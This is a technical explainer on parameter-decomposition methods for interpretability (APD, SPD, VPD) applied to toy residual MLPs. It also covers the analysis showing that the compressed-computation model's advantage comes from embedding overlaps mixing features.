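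The selected components might also produce the right output through a different computation than the network uses. For the residual MLPs, Braun and colleagues therefore added a loss term that makes the neurons' activations match the original network's as well. They weren't sure how closely the activations should match. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused mechanisms add some noise to the neurons' inputs, which the ReLUs then filter out, and a reduced network shouldn't have to reproduce that noise.

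The simplicity loss stands in for rank. Every matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. APD penalises the selected components by

$$L_{simplicity}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p},$$

where λ_{c,l,m} is singular value m of component c in matrix l. The inner sum is the Schatten norm of the matrix raised to the power p. With p = 0.9, the value used for the residual MLPs, a matrix with a single singular value of 1 costs 1, while a matrix with two of 0.5 costs about 1.07. The penalty thus favours concentrating a component's strength in fewer directions.

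The total is

$$L = L_{faithfulness} + \beta L_{minimality} + \alpha L_{simplicity},$$

plus the activation-matching term. For the one-layer model, β was 1 and α was 10, and training ran for 40,000 steps. Braun and colleagues also tried a version without k that penalises the attributions themselves. In early trials it worked less well, and they didn't know why.

### The one-layer model

Braun and colleagues hoped for 100 components but trained 130, because components often "die" during training, meaning that no training input activates them anymore. The extra components make it more likely that every feature ends up with one that still activates.

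The researchers compared the result with the target network by calculating neuron contributions (read weight times write weight, for each neuron and feature) separately for each component. For each feature, one component had large contributions from the same neurons as the target network. So attribution-based parameter decomposition separated the weights by function, even though every neuron serves several features. It divided not only W_in but also W_out by feature, a result that stochastic parameter decomposition later contradicted.

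The contributions in the components were somewhat smaller than in the target. Braun and colleagues had already seen this shrinkage when they applied APD to the 2022 model of superposition, where it is easier to measure. The components there pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for forty features in ten, but they were only about 89% and 94% of the right length, respectively. The simplicity loss probably contributes to the shrinkage, because it falls whenever a singular value shrinks, even if the rank stays the same. The sum can still be faithful if other components contain the missing part.

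Braun and colleagues attributed much of the shrinkage in the residual MLP to their choice of k. One feature is active per input on average, so the natural value would be 1. They chose 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than APD could select components for. They justified this with a batch size of 256, where it leaves a reasonable margin. However, their listed training settings use batches of 2,048, which contain 2,048 active features on average, give or take about 45, while k = 1.28 selects 2,621 components. In practically every batch, APD therefore has to select hundreds more components than there are active features.

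The decomposition spread the computation for some features over several components. Braun and colleagues tested this on inputs with one active feature. With k = 1.28, the decomposed model closely matched the target model on all features. When they allowed exactly one component per input, the error became large for a non-negligible share of the features, mostly those that normally used more than one component.

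Training with k = 1 reduced the problem but caused the opposite one, with more components fully representing two features. Roughly half of all batches then have more active features than selections, so a component that handles two features at once lowers the minimality loss. In a summary of the paper, Apollo Research, where the team worked, acknowledged such mixing of mechanisms and suspected that the top-k selection caused it.

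Sharkey told Filan that the team chose k by searching for values that yielded the known mechanisms. The experiment therefore shows that APD can recover roughly the expected components under some settings, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar network would have no known mechanisms to guide the choice of k. Braun and colleagues reported that the weights on the losses also strongly affected the outcome, while the learning-rate schedule, number of steps and batch size made little difference. They had fewer problems with sensitivity to settings in larger toy models and hoped it would decline with scale.

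### Removing half the components

Comparing contributions can confirm that some component performs the computation for feature 42, but not that the other components do nothing when only feature 42 is active. APD's training doesn't fully ensure this either. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition that would meet the training criteria while revealing nothing about the target network's mechanisms. All components but one are small expert networks, each good at part of the task but unrelated to how the target works. The last component is the target's weights minus the sum of the experts. These components sum exactly to the target's weights, and one expert is enough for any input.

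A stricter condition excludes such cases by requiring that removing any combination of the unused components, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The false decomposition fails this condition because its last component makes sense only with all the experts present. APD doesn't train for the condition, so Braun and colleagues tested it afterwards on random combinations.

In each run they removed 50 components, half the number that the task calls for. In "scrubbed" runs they spared the components for the currently active features. In "anti-scrubbed" runs they made sure to remove them. (The terms come from causal scrubbing, an earlier way of testing explanations of a network by altering the parts that an explanation treats as irrelevant.)

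In 10,000 scrubbed runs with feature 42 set to 1 and every other feature set to zero, the MLP's output differed only slightly from the target network's. Across the training data, scrubbing didn't greatly increase the squared error relative to the target, but anti-scrubbing did. This is good evidence against anything like the decomposition into unrelated experts, and it suggests that most components had specialised.

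The distribution of errors had two peaks for both kinds of run. Braun and colleagues traced this to components that also hold part of another feature's mechanism. Suppose that the component for feature 7 holds part of the mechanism for feature 42. When feature 42 is active, a scrubbed run keeps component 42 but may remove component 7. The error is high if component 7 is removed, because part of the needed computation is missing, and low otherwise. An anti-scrubbed run removes component 42 but may keep component 7, which supplies part of the answer and makes the error lower than usual. The test therefore confirms in general that the components are specialised, but it also shows that some had not fully separated.

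### Two layers

For the two-layer model, Braun and colleagues trained 200 components for 10,000 steps and expected about 100 to die. The method worked unchanged with the second layer because each component is a vector over all the decomposed weights.

The components again corresponded closely to single features, and their large contributions came from neurons in both layers, as in the target network. Removing half of the components gave similar results to before. Finding components that span both layers is the clearest advantage over methods that work on one layer at a time, which would have to find the two halves of each mechanism separately and then match them.

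However, more components served two features than in the one-layer model, and some features were again spread over several components at k = 1.28. Lowering k to 1 again reduced this spreading but caused more components to serve two features.

Forcing each component to have rank one in every matrix helped with both merging and splitting. A rank-one W_in reads only one direction of the residual stream, so it can't pass two features separately to different sets of neurons. This meant no component could fully represent two features. With merging ruled out, Braun and colleagues could lower k, and even at 1.28 the splitting almost disappeared. Apollo Research reported that limiting the rank also tended to make the method more stable.

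This fix makes APD less general. It suits these models because each presumed mechanism reads one feature and writes one result, but APD was also meant to find larger mechanisms. Sharkey's example was the days of the week. Language models appear to arrange them in a circle, so a computation on them may be best described as a single two-dimensional object.

The simplicity criterion also treats a component as more complex when its function is spread over more layers. A function computed within one layer needs at least rank one in two matrices, W_in and W_out. If the network spreads the function over both layers, it needs at least rank one in four matrices, although the computation is essentially the same. Braun and colleagues would have preferred a measure that doesn't depend on how a network divides its computation among layers. They speculated that a variant of the local learning coefficient,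 which measures how freely a network's weights can vary without changing what it does, might work. They expected that APD would still find mechanisms that span many layers, but with more difficulty than those that span few.

### The hand-coded network

APD was least reliable on the one residual MLP whose mechanisms are known for certain, the two-layer network with hand-set weights and four switches. Each of its four functions has the form

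$$F_i(x) = a\cos(bx + c) + d\sin(ex + f) + g,$$

with its own random coefficients. The stream holds x, the four switches and one dimension for the output. Braun and colleagues picked each function's ten neurons at random, so most functions are spread over both layers. A function's value therefore isn't available in the stream until the last layer has added its share.

No neuron serves two functions, so this network should be easier to decompose than the trained ones. The correct decomposition has four components, each with the weights of ten neurons. Each switch is on with probability 0.05, so on average 0.2 functions are active per input, and k was set slightly higher, at about 0.22.

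In the best case, the selected components reproduced the network's output almost perfectly, and each component held mostly the weights of one function. But some components had nonzero weights where the target network has none. Two components were missing their output weights in one layer, and other components seemed to have absorbed those weights. Braun and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example from many runs, and that minor changes to the settings made the results diverge widely.

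They suspected the hand-set weights, and also suggested that the simplicity loss may penalise a component too heavily for having a few weights in a separate layer. Sharkey blamed the gradient attributions, which he said "just didn't play nice" with a network that had looked easy. If he is right, such methods should not be judged on outputs alone, because a decomposition can match a network's outputs almost perfectly, as this one did, and still assign some of its weights to the wrong mechanism.

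## Why does stochastic decomposition split the input weights by feature but not the output weights?

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues designed to replace APD, divided the one-layer model's input weights into 100 parts, one for each feature, but didn't divide the output weights by feature. Linear algebra explains most of the difference. The layer reads 100 features from a 1,000-dimensional stream, which has room for 100 independent directions. Its 50 neurons then turn those features into 100 activation patterns, but at most 50 of these can be linearly independent.

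### Rank-one parts and random masks

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W^{l} \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^{l}_{c}\,(V^{l}_{c})^{T}.$$

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its reading vector V_c and outputs its writing vector U_c multiplied by the result. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the rank of the matrix.

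This saves a lot of memory. In the one-layer model, a subcomponent has 1,050 numbers (1,000 for the residual stream and 50 for the neurons), while an APD component has 100,000. With 100 subcomponents for W_in and 100 for W_out, the subcomponents hold 210,000 numbers, compared with APD's 13 million. The drawback is that a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices is split across several subcomponents, which then have to be grouped. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't need an algorithm to do this for these toy models, because it was easy to see which subcomponents were active on the same inputs.

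SPD also has to determine how much each subcomponent matters on a given input, which it expresses as a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. At 0, any fraction of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the network's output, and at 1, none of it can. Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so a tiny neural network for each subcomponent predicts it. The tiny network's only input is the dot product V_c · a, where a is the vector that enters the weight matrix.

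Training tests these predictions by weakening subcomponents at random. At each step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1),$$

which is equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole. One with an importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can lose any amount. The masked subcomponents add up to a new set of weights W′, and the reconstruction loss is the distance D between the outputs of the masked network and the original:

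$$L_{recon}(x) = D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),\ f(x\,|\,W)\big).$$

If a predicted importance is too low, the masks remove something that matters and the loss rises. Masking every matrix at once makes this loss noisy, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a second version that masks one matrix at a time but still measures the error at the network's final output.

Both losses would be easy to satisfy by predicting an importance of 1 everywhere, because the masks would then do nothing. A penalty on importance prevents this:

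$$L_{importance}(x) = \sum_{l,c} |g^{l}_{c}(x)|^{p},$$

with p = 2 for the residual MLPs. A squared penalty may look as if it would reward splitting one subcomponent into two with an importance of ½ each. But if the network needs the whole, it needs both halves in full, and two importances of 1 cost more than one.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{faithfulness} + \beta_1 L_{recon} + \beta_2 L_{layerwise} + \beta_3 L_{importance},$$

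where the faithfulness loss makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights, as in APD. For the one-layer model β₁ and β₂ were 1, β₃ was 0.00001, and training took 30,000 steps.

The random masks turn one of APD's checks into a training objective. Braun and colleagues removed unused components in random combinations to test whether they were irrelevant, but could only do this after training. Bushnaq and colleagues credit Stefan Heimersheim with suggesting training on an early version of this test. Training with the masks rules out the false decomposition into unrelated expert networks plus a remainder. The remainder would have an importance of 0, so the masks would add a random fraction of it to every run and spoil the output.

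SPD also doesn't need k, the number of active components that APD's users had to guess. Users still have to choose β₃, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that results are much less sensitive to it than to k. Instead of using gradient attributions, SPD removes parts and measures the effect. Nearly every subcomponent receives a training signal on every input, so one that is wrongly inactive can recover, whereas APD updated only the components it had selected.

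Finally, the loss doesn't penalise the size of subcomponents, so it doesn't push them to shrink. On the 2022 model of superposition, the subcomponents had 99% of the correct length with five features and 101% with forty, compared with 89% and 94% for APD. The importances do shrink a little, but this is mostly harmless, because an importance of 0.95 where 1 would be correct only lets the masks remove 5% of the subcomponent.

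### The one-layer result

In the one-layer model, each of the 100 subcomponents of W_in served a different feature. When Bushnaq and colleagues set one feature to 0.75 and the rest to zero, only one subcomponent of W_in was active, and its neuron contributions closely matched the target network's for that feature. Unlike some of APD's components, these subcomponents didn't include part of a second feature's mechanism.

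The count of 100 is weaker evidence than it looks, because SPD had only 100 subcomponents available for each matrix in this run and could not have found more. The deeper models are better evidence because SPD had several times as many available there.

W_out also had 100 subcomponents available but used only 50, and a single active feature activated many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that all 50 belong to one component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix. The individual subcomponents then have no meaning of their own, because the matrix can be split into 50 subcomponents in infinitely many ways, just as a plane can be described by infinitely many pairs of axes.

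The same thing happens in a simpler network, a five-feature superposition model with an identity matrix inserted into its two-dimensional hidden layer. The identity matrix returns its input unchanged. SPD split the embedding matrix into five subcomponents, one per feature, but found only two in the identity matrix, which together make up the identity. In a network with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions, it found ten subcomponents in the identity matrix. APD failed on these networks.

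W_out isn't quite one indivisible block, though. When a neuron's ReLU returns zero on an input, removing its column of W_out doesn't change the output. Splitting W_out by neuron should therefore need fewer active parts than a split in which all 50 are always necessary. This still splits W_out by neuron rather than by feature, so it doesn't reproduce APD's answer.

### Why did APD split the output weights?

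Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's division of W_out into roughly 100 parts to a poorly chosen k. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the right decomposition has 100 components for W_in and one for W_out, an average input needs one W_in component for its one active feature. The W_out component has to be active whenever any feature is, which is the case for 63% of inputs. That makes 1.63 active components per input on average, but Braun and colleagues reported results for k = 1.28 and k = 1. Both values are too low for a separate output component, so APD had to split W_out among the feature components.

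A larger k might not have been enough. APD's simplicity loss penalizes a selected component for each direction it uses, so a rank-50 component would add a far larger penalty on every input than a rank-one share of W_out. SPD's penalty is also higher with 50 active subcomponents than with one. SPD uses 50 only because the random masks make the lower-penalty alternative inaccurate.

Bushnaq and colleagues showed what happens when that balance shifts by training SPD with different values of β₃:

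- When β₃ was too low, a single feature activated many subcomponents of W_in, because using extra ones cost almost nothing.
- At the value they chose, each subcomponent of W_in served one feature and W_out had 50 subcomponents.
- When β₃ was too high, W_out split into approximately one subcomponent per feature. Many of these also had a small importance for other features, their importance for their own feature fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high.

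SPD gives a result close to APD's when it puts too much weight on using few parts and too little on reproducing the network. The difference between the two methods' results is therefore partly a matter of how much error to accept. SPD's usual result is better supported, because its by-feature split of W_out came with a visible loss of accuracy.

In an unfamiliar network, poor reconstruction and a lack of importances near 1 can be signs that β₃ is too high. A β₃ that is too low is harder to recognise, because the outputs are accurate and nobody knows how many parts there should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest planting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, in the network and checking whether SPD recovers it.

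### Why 100 patterns don't fit into 50 dimensions

Suppose we want to split a matrix so that part i matters only when feature i is active. Let a_i be the vector that enters the matrix when feature i is the only active one. For W_in this is the feature's embedding direction, and for W_out it is the pattern of activations across the 50 neurons. If nothing after the matrix can cancel what a part writes, then removing part j is harmless for feature i only if part j reads nothing from a_i. The reading vectors must satisfy

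$$v_j \cdot a_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad v_i \cdot a_i \neq 0.$$

Such reading vectors exist exactly when the vectors a_i are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If a_3 were equal to 2a_1 − a_2, for example, any reading vector perpendicular to a_1 and a_2 would also be perpendicular to a_3, so part 3 could not respond to its own feature without also responding to feature 1 or 2.

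The embedding directions meet this condition because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. They don't have to be perpendicular. The reading vector for feature 7 points along what remains of the feature's direction after subtracting everything it shares with the other 99. The subtraction removes about a tenth of the direction's squared length, since the other 99 span about a tenth of the space. The reading vector therefore points about 18 degrees away from the feature's direction and has to be about 5% longer to read the feature at full strength.

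The matching writing vector for feature i is

$$u_i = W_{in} W_{E[:,i]},$$

the list of strengths with which the 50 neurons read that feature. The parts then add up to W_in on every vector that the embedding can produce. The reading vectors can point any way they like in the remaining 900 dimensions, which gives enough freedom to match W_in there as well.

The same approach fails for W_out because the 100 activation patterns lie in a space of 50 dimensions, so at most 50 of them can be independent. There are actually up to 200 patterns, since a feature's positive and negative values turn on different neurons. Whatever an unused part writes along the feature directions also reaches the output, because only the unembedding follows W_out in the output formula of Braun and colleagues, and it is linear.

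We can also calculate a minimum error for a by-feature split of W_out. Suppose that each of the 100 parts reads its own feature's pattern with strength 1, and put all the readings v_j · a_i into a 100 × 100 matrix. The patterns have only 50 dimensions, so the matrix has rank at most 50. If a square matrix of rank r has diagonal entries that sum to T, its squared entries sum to at least T²/r, which here is 100²/50 = 200. The squared diagonal entries sum to 100, so the squared unwanted readings sum to at least another 100. That is an average of at least 1 per feature, the same as the square of the reading we want. For n features in d dimensions, the minimum average is n/d − 1 per feature.

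In the two-neuron layer from the earlier worked example, setting one feature to 1 and the others to zero produces the activations (1, 0) for feature 1, (0, 1) for feature 2 and (0.5, 0.5) for feature 3. W_in splits easily by feature because each feature has its own dimension of the stream. Splitting W_out the same way fails because a part that responds only to feature 3 would need a nonzero reading vector perpendicular to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no such vector exists in two dimensions.

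We could still split that W_out into three parts that each write to one output and sum to the original matrix. But when feature 1 is active, the original layer leaks 0.5 onto output 3, and part 3 writes this leak. Removing part 3 changes the output from (1, 0, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0). This is closer to the correct answer but further from what the network does, and SPD compares its output with the network's. Splitting W_out by output therefore doesn't accurately describe what the layer computes, though it could reasonably describe what the layer is for if we regard the leaks as noise.

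This problem arises in any layer that computes more functions than it has neurons, because the layer has more activation patterns than neuron dimensions. If the layer's output reaches the network's output through linear steps alone, W_out can't be split exactly by function. The argument doesn't depend on how SPD predicts causal importance, so a better predictor wouldn't make an exact split possible.

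### Two and three layers

Bushnaq and colleagues got the same pattern in the deeper models, including the three-layer one, where APD had struggled.

| Layers | Subcomponents available per matrix | Components found in the input weights | Rank of the output component | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 50, across both layers | 50,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 102 | 51, across all three layers | 200,000 |

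Each component in the input weights uses neurons from every layer, and its contributions resemble the target network's for one feature. Every SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so SPD doesn't join the layers itself. The component for feature 7, for example, is the group of subcomponents, one in each layer's W_in, that are active when feature 7 is.

The output component also spans the layers only in the sense that its subcomponents are active together, in this case for every feature. The usual rule groups subcomponents that are active together, so it treats these as a single component. But the same rule would merge any two mechanisms that the network always uses, so the evidence that W_out¹ and W_out² form one mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the input components, which are active only for particular features.

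The residual connection carries the first layer's output directly to the model's output, as well as feeding it into the second layer. The second layer's ReLUs therefore can't remove interference from the first layer's output, which might have made that layer's output weights easier to split.

The results were less clean in the two- and three-layer models than in the one-layer model, and they depended on the random seed. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents' contributions were systematically a little larger than the target network's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why this happened only with two layers, but they suspect poorly chosen settings. For the three-layer model, SPD needed half the importance penalty and larger prediction networks (128 hidden neurons instead of 16). Training had converged by about 70,000 steps.

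According to Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, many importances in the three-layer model were slightly above zero, but the components involved had little influence on the masked network. Leakage from earlier layers could explain these small importances, because a subcomponent for feature 7 may then receive a faint signal when only feature 12 is active. The weaker importance penalty could also be the cause, and nobody has reported a test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

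In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner later tested the grouping step on 20 published decompositions of these models: five SPD decompositions for each depth, and five of the two-layer model made with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), SPD's successor. An algorithm grouped the subcomponents, and Mayner compared the groups with mechanism labels calculated from the weights. He scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

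Grouping subcomponents by how often they were important together scored 1.000 for one and two layers, 0.999 for three layers and 0.970 for VPD. A method based on the gradients of the outputs, which Mayner had predicted would do better, averaged −0.012. An algorithm can therefore recover the groupings that Bushnaq and colleagues identified by inspection, at least when it is given the correct number of groups, as it was for these scores.

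The experiment provides less evidence for any explanation of the output weights. In the VPD decompositions, all ten output matrices failed a check on the alignment of their write directions. Mayner left them out, so the VPD score describes only the input weights.

### Could SPD have found anything else?

When the paper came out, a critic argued in an online discussion that SPD's faithfulness requirement determines the result in advance. Because each weight matrix is a linear map, SPD will find one part per input vector if those vectors are linearly independent, and will return the whole map if there are too many for that. On this view, SPD can only find a basis or the entire matrix, and the one-layer model shows one case of each.

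The objection is strong for W_in. The writing vectors that SPD found are the columns of W_in W_E, which anyone who knows the embedding can calculate with one matrix multiplication. Even a random W_in would split by feature, as long as each feature affected the output. The result is therefore a fair test of SPD, which wasn't given the features in advance, but it shows almost nothing about what the network learned.

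One of the paper's authors replied that the objection leaves out the nonlinear functions. SPD removes a part and measures the effect at the network's output, after any ReLUs that follow the matrix. Those ReLUs can erase the interference that makes a split impossible in the purely linear case.

The 2022 model of superposition illustrates how. If its five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon and feature 1 has the value 1, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With a bias of −0.31, the ReLU returns zero for every feature except the first. Weakening the other four parts moves their readings closer to zero, and the ReLU still returns zero. One can therefore remove any combination of those four parts, even though five reading vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent.

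The reply is correct in general, but the residual MLPs don't demonstrate it. Their embedding directions are independent, so the ReLU isn't needed to split W_in, and no nonlinear function follows W_out. The critic also doubted that SPD could find more parts in a matrix than its larger dimension. The author was confident that it could and mentioned a preliminary result from a tiny language model, but acknowledged that no toy model in the paper showed it directly.

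The critic also expected the parts to sum to more than the network's weights in superposition, because several computations use the same weight. The author disagreed. In the known constructions, a weight of 0.3 might consist of 0.2 from one circuit and 0.1 from another, and the circuits add up to exactly the network's weights. Circuits interfere because one circuit's weights act on another's activations, which doesn't require counting any weight twice.

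Faithfulness alone also rules out less than the critic suggested. The false decomposition into expert networks plus a remainder sums exactly to the original weights, but the random masks rule it out. VPD, the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also makes the sum exact with a remainder, adding one component per matrix for whatever the subcomponents leave out. That component always has an importance of 0, so the masks can remove any amount of it.

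The sharpest disagreement was over W_out, which the critic wanted split into parts that each carry one function's result back to the residual stream. In a transformer, every MLP layer's output also has a direct route to the final output, so SPD might leave W_out whole in every layer. The author thought leaving it whole was correct. A network that computes in superposition can usually do little better than apply W_out as a single map, because reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise. The author had assumed the opposite until Linda Linsefors corrected the mistake. In the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues thank her for corrections that helped them interpret this model.

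Linear algebra supports the "one map of rank 50" account of what a decomposition of W_out can achieve. But that account leaves out the most interesting part, which is how 50 neurons provide usable results for 100 functions.

### When the stream has more features than dimensions

The residual stream in these models has ten times as many dimensions as features, so the features are not crowded in the input to W_in. Interpretability researchers expect the residual streams of language models to hold more features than dimensions.

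An exact split of W_in would cause problems even before the number of features reaches the limit of 1,000, the number of dimensions in the stream. As the number of features grows, each reading vector has to be orthogonal to more directions, so it must be longer to read its own feature at full strength. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, its length is about 1.05 for 100 features and more than 3 for 900. A longer reading vector amplifies any noise in the stream. Above 1,000 features, an exact split of W_in is impossible, as it is for W_out. At 2,000 features, the squared unwanted readings again sum to at least 1 per feature on average.

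W_in still has an advantage because the unwanted readings would be spread over 1,999 parts, so each could be as small as about 0.02, and the ReLUs that follow can filter out faint signals. Whether SPD could then separate the features would depend on how well the ReLUs did this and how much error the researcher accepted.

Many small errors partly cancel under random masks. VPD also searches for the masks that do the most damage, and under those the errors can add up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* warns that requiring complete robustness to such masks could rule out decompositions we would intuitively accept, because the search can exploit interference from unused circuits. The paper gives no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require.

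Crowding can also cause SPD to merge mechanisms that it should separate. If two features feed the neurons in exactly the same proportions, a single rank-one part can read both, and the importance penalty does not favor splitting it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a construction with 64 circuits in layers of width 21, where groups of eight circuits share the same neurons. Each group sums to a rank-one matrix, so eight parts, rather than 64, would be enough to satisfy SPD's losses. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a part's frequency of use, so that eight rarely used parts incur a smaller total penalty than one part that is active eight times as often.

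In the online discussion, the critic proposed a harder case, in which a layer recognises more pairs of words than the residual stream has dimensions. SPD's author expected W_in to split into one part for each pair. Standard residual MLPs can't be used to test that prediction because their features are independent from the start.

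## Does the standard model really compute more functions than it has neurons?

The compressed computation model probably doesn't compute more functions than it has neurons in the sense its designers intended. It does beat the naive loss, but its whole advantage seems to come from an unintended effect of the architecture. The residual connection slightly mixes the input features on their way to the output, and the MLP layer lowers the loss by using that mixing. Without the mixing, a trained network does no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

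### The evidence in favour

The trained one-layer model has a loss of about 0.06 per active feature, compared with 0.0833 for the naive solution. It also treats all 100 features alike, and its output curves roughly follow the target's shape but undershoot it.

Braun and colleagues attributed the undershoot to the squared error. Larger output weights would bring the active feature's output closer to its target but enlarge the errors on the other 99 outputs, and the total loss would rise.

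They measured only how much of the output noise came from the MLP and how much came from the embedding. Most came from the MLP, which seemed to rule out the embedding as the explanation, but this measurement couldn't show whether the MLP's weights had adapted to the embedding's overlaps.

### The task the layer actually learns

The target x + ReLU(x) assumes that the residual connection delivers x to the output, which leaves the MLP to supply ReLU(x). Because the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding, the residual connection actually delivers W_E^T W_E x, which is only approximately x. Bhagat and colleagues worked out what follows from the difference. Entry (i, j) of W_E^T W_E is the overlap between the directions of features i and j. The diagonal entries are exactly 1, because every direction has length 1, but the others aren't zero. The difference from a perfect copy is the mixing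 matrix

$$M = I - W_E^{T} W_E,$$

where I is the identity matrix. (The main text of their paper writes the product in the other order. The derivation in its appendix needs this one, with a column of W_E for each feature.) If MLP(x) is what the layer adds to the output, subtracting the output from the target gives

$$y - \hat{y} = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - (I - M)\,x - \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx - \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

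This is exactly the error of a plain one-layer MLP, with no residual connection, whose target is ReLU(x) + Mx. The two networks can also compute the same functions. The 100 feature directions are linearly independent, so the original model can produce any set of weights from features to neurons with a suitable W_in.

Suppose the directions of features 7 and 12 overlap by 0.03. When feature 7 is 1 and feature 12 is inactive, the residual connection adds 0.03 to output 12, where the target is zero. The MLP can remove that error only by adding −0.03 to the same output.

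The off-diagonal entries of M are small, typically 1/√1000 or about 0.03. But each feature overlaps with 99 others, and when it has the value 1, the squared errors on those outputs sum to about 0.1. The ReLU that the MLP has to supply for the same feature has a squared size of 1, so the total squared error from mixing is a tenth as large, which is not negligible.

Mixing also affects negative inputs, for which the ReLU is zero. Averaged over all values of an active feature, mixing adds about 0.033 to the loss of a network that doesn't correct for it, so a naive network that ignored M would have a loss of about 0.116 on the original task, rather than 0.083. The trained model reaches 0.06, even though one would expect mixing to make the task harder.

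### Changing the mixing matrix

The plain MLP let Bhagat and colleagues keep the ReLU task and vary M. They trained only W_in and W_out, with the same batch size and learning rate as the original model, for 10,000 batches that contained at least one active feature. With M calculated from a random embedding, the plain MLP reproduced the original results.

They then replaced M with other matrices:

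- With independent random entries, the network still beat the naive loss on sparse inputs, and its loss varied with sparsity in much the same way.
- With random entries arranged symmetrically, so that M_ij = M_ji as in the embedding case, the results matched the original almost exactly.
- With M set to zero, the network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs.

The zero case is the most important of these because a network that used sparsity to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons should do at least as well when its labels contain only those ReLUs.

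The loss also depends on the size of M's entries. Bhagat and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and trained networks for values of σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell almost linearly as σ increased from zero, reached its minimum near σ = 0.03, and then rose.

The original embedding also has a typical overlap of about 0.03, close to the best value. Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence, saying the original team chose 1,000 dimensions for unrelated reasons. But the choice may be related to the overlap, since Braun and colleagues say they chose the wide stream because the trained network beat the naive baseline there and narrower streams performed worse. In 100 dimensions the typical overlap is 0.1, above the range Bhagat and colleagues tried. Choosing a width at which the model beats the baseline would favour a width at which the mixing helps most.

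The model could still be defended if the mixing only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. Bhagat and colleagues, who say this was the original team's hypothesis, tested it by training a network with mixing and then continuing its training on clean labels, with M set to zero. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above. So the mixing isn't just a training aid, and the network hadn't found a better way of computing the ReLUs that gradient descent could preserve.

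### Why does mixing make the task easier?

Counting dimensions gives part of the answer. When only one feature is active, the MLP's outputs are weighted sums of the 50 columns of its output weights, so they lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions. On clean labels, the target for feature j at value 1 is a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. These 100 vectors are perpendicular to each other, and their squared distances from any 50-dimensional subspace sum to 100 − 50 = 50.

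That is an average of ½ per feature. Multiplying by 1/6, the average of ReLU(x)² for an active feature, gives 1/12, or 0.0833. So on inputs with one active feature and clean labels, no 50-neuron network of this kind can beat the naive loss under squared error, however it shares its neurons, which means the zero-mixing result wasn't a failure of training.

With mixing, the targets are no longer perpendicular. For positive values of feature j, the target is column j of I + M. An eigenvector of M is a pattern across the 100 features that M only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues range from about −0.7 to 0.5, so I + M shrinks some patterns to about 0.3 of their size and enlarges others to about 1.5. A layer that can output only 50 dimensions should use them for the enlarged patterns. It then leaves out less than half of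 the total.

A rough calculation with those eigenvalues gives a lowest possible loss of about 0.058 for inputs with one active feature, close to the trained model's loss of about 0.06. For a feature with the value 1, the same calculation predicts an average output of 1.63 (1 from the residual connection and 0.63 from the MLP). Braun and colleagues measured about 1.6.

It also explains why the model treats the features equally. The embedding is random and favours no feature, so the enlarged patterns are spread over all 100. A layer that keeps these 50 patterns will respond about equally to every feature. The uniform curves can therefore arise without any separate computations, even though they had looked like a sign of 100 of them.

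The results of varying σ also fit this account. At small σ, the enlarged patterns reduce the loss in proportion to σ, while the mixing that the layer can't reproduce adds error in proportion to σ². As σ increases, the loss therefore falls almost linearly at first and later rises.

### The trained weights

Bhagat and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the weights. The neurons' read and write directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. The effect is slightly stronger with the closely related singular vectors of I + M.

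They also multiplied the two weight matrices together, ignoring the ReLUs, and tested how well the product W_out W_in preserved each of these directions. It preserved about the top 50, with a sharp drop after that. The drop alone isn't very informative, because a product that passes through 50 neurons has to lose at least 50 of the 100 directions. But only M distinguishes the directions the network kept from those it lost. M's singular values decline smoothly, with no natural break at 50.

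The entries of W_out W_in are strongly correlated with those of M, apart from the diagonal entries, which are shifted upwards by a constant. The shift presumably helps compute the ReLU part of the target. So some of what looks like leakage between features is useful, because it cancels overlaps in the residual connection.

W_in was mostly non-negative, and both weight matrices had a small number of large entries. When the input weights are non-negative and only one feature is active, every neuron that receives it turns on if the feature is positive and off if it is negative. The layer therefore applies W_out W_in to positive values and returns zero for negative ones, which gives each feature a ReLU-shaped response.

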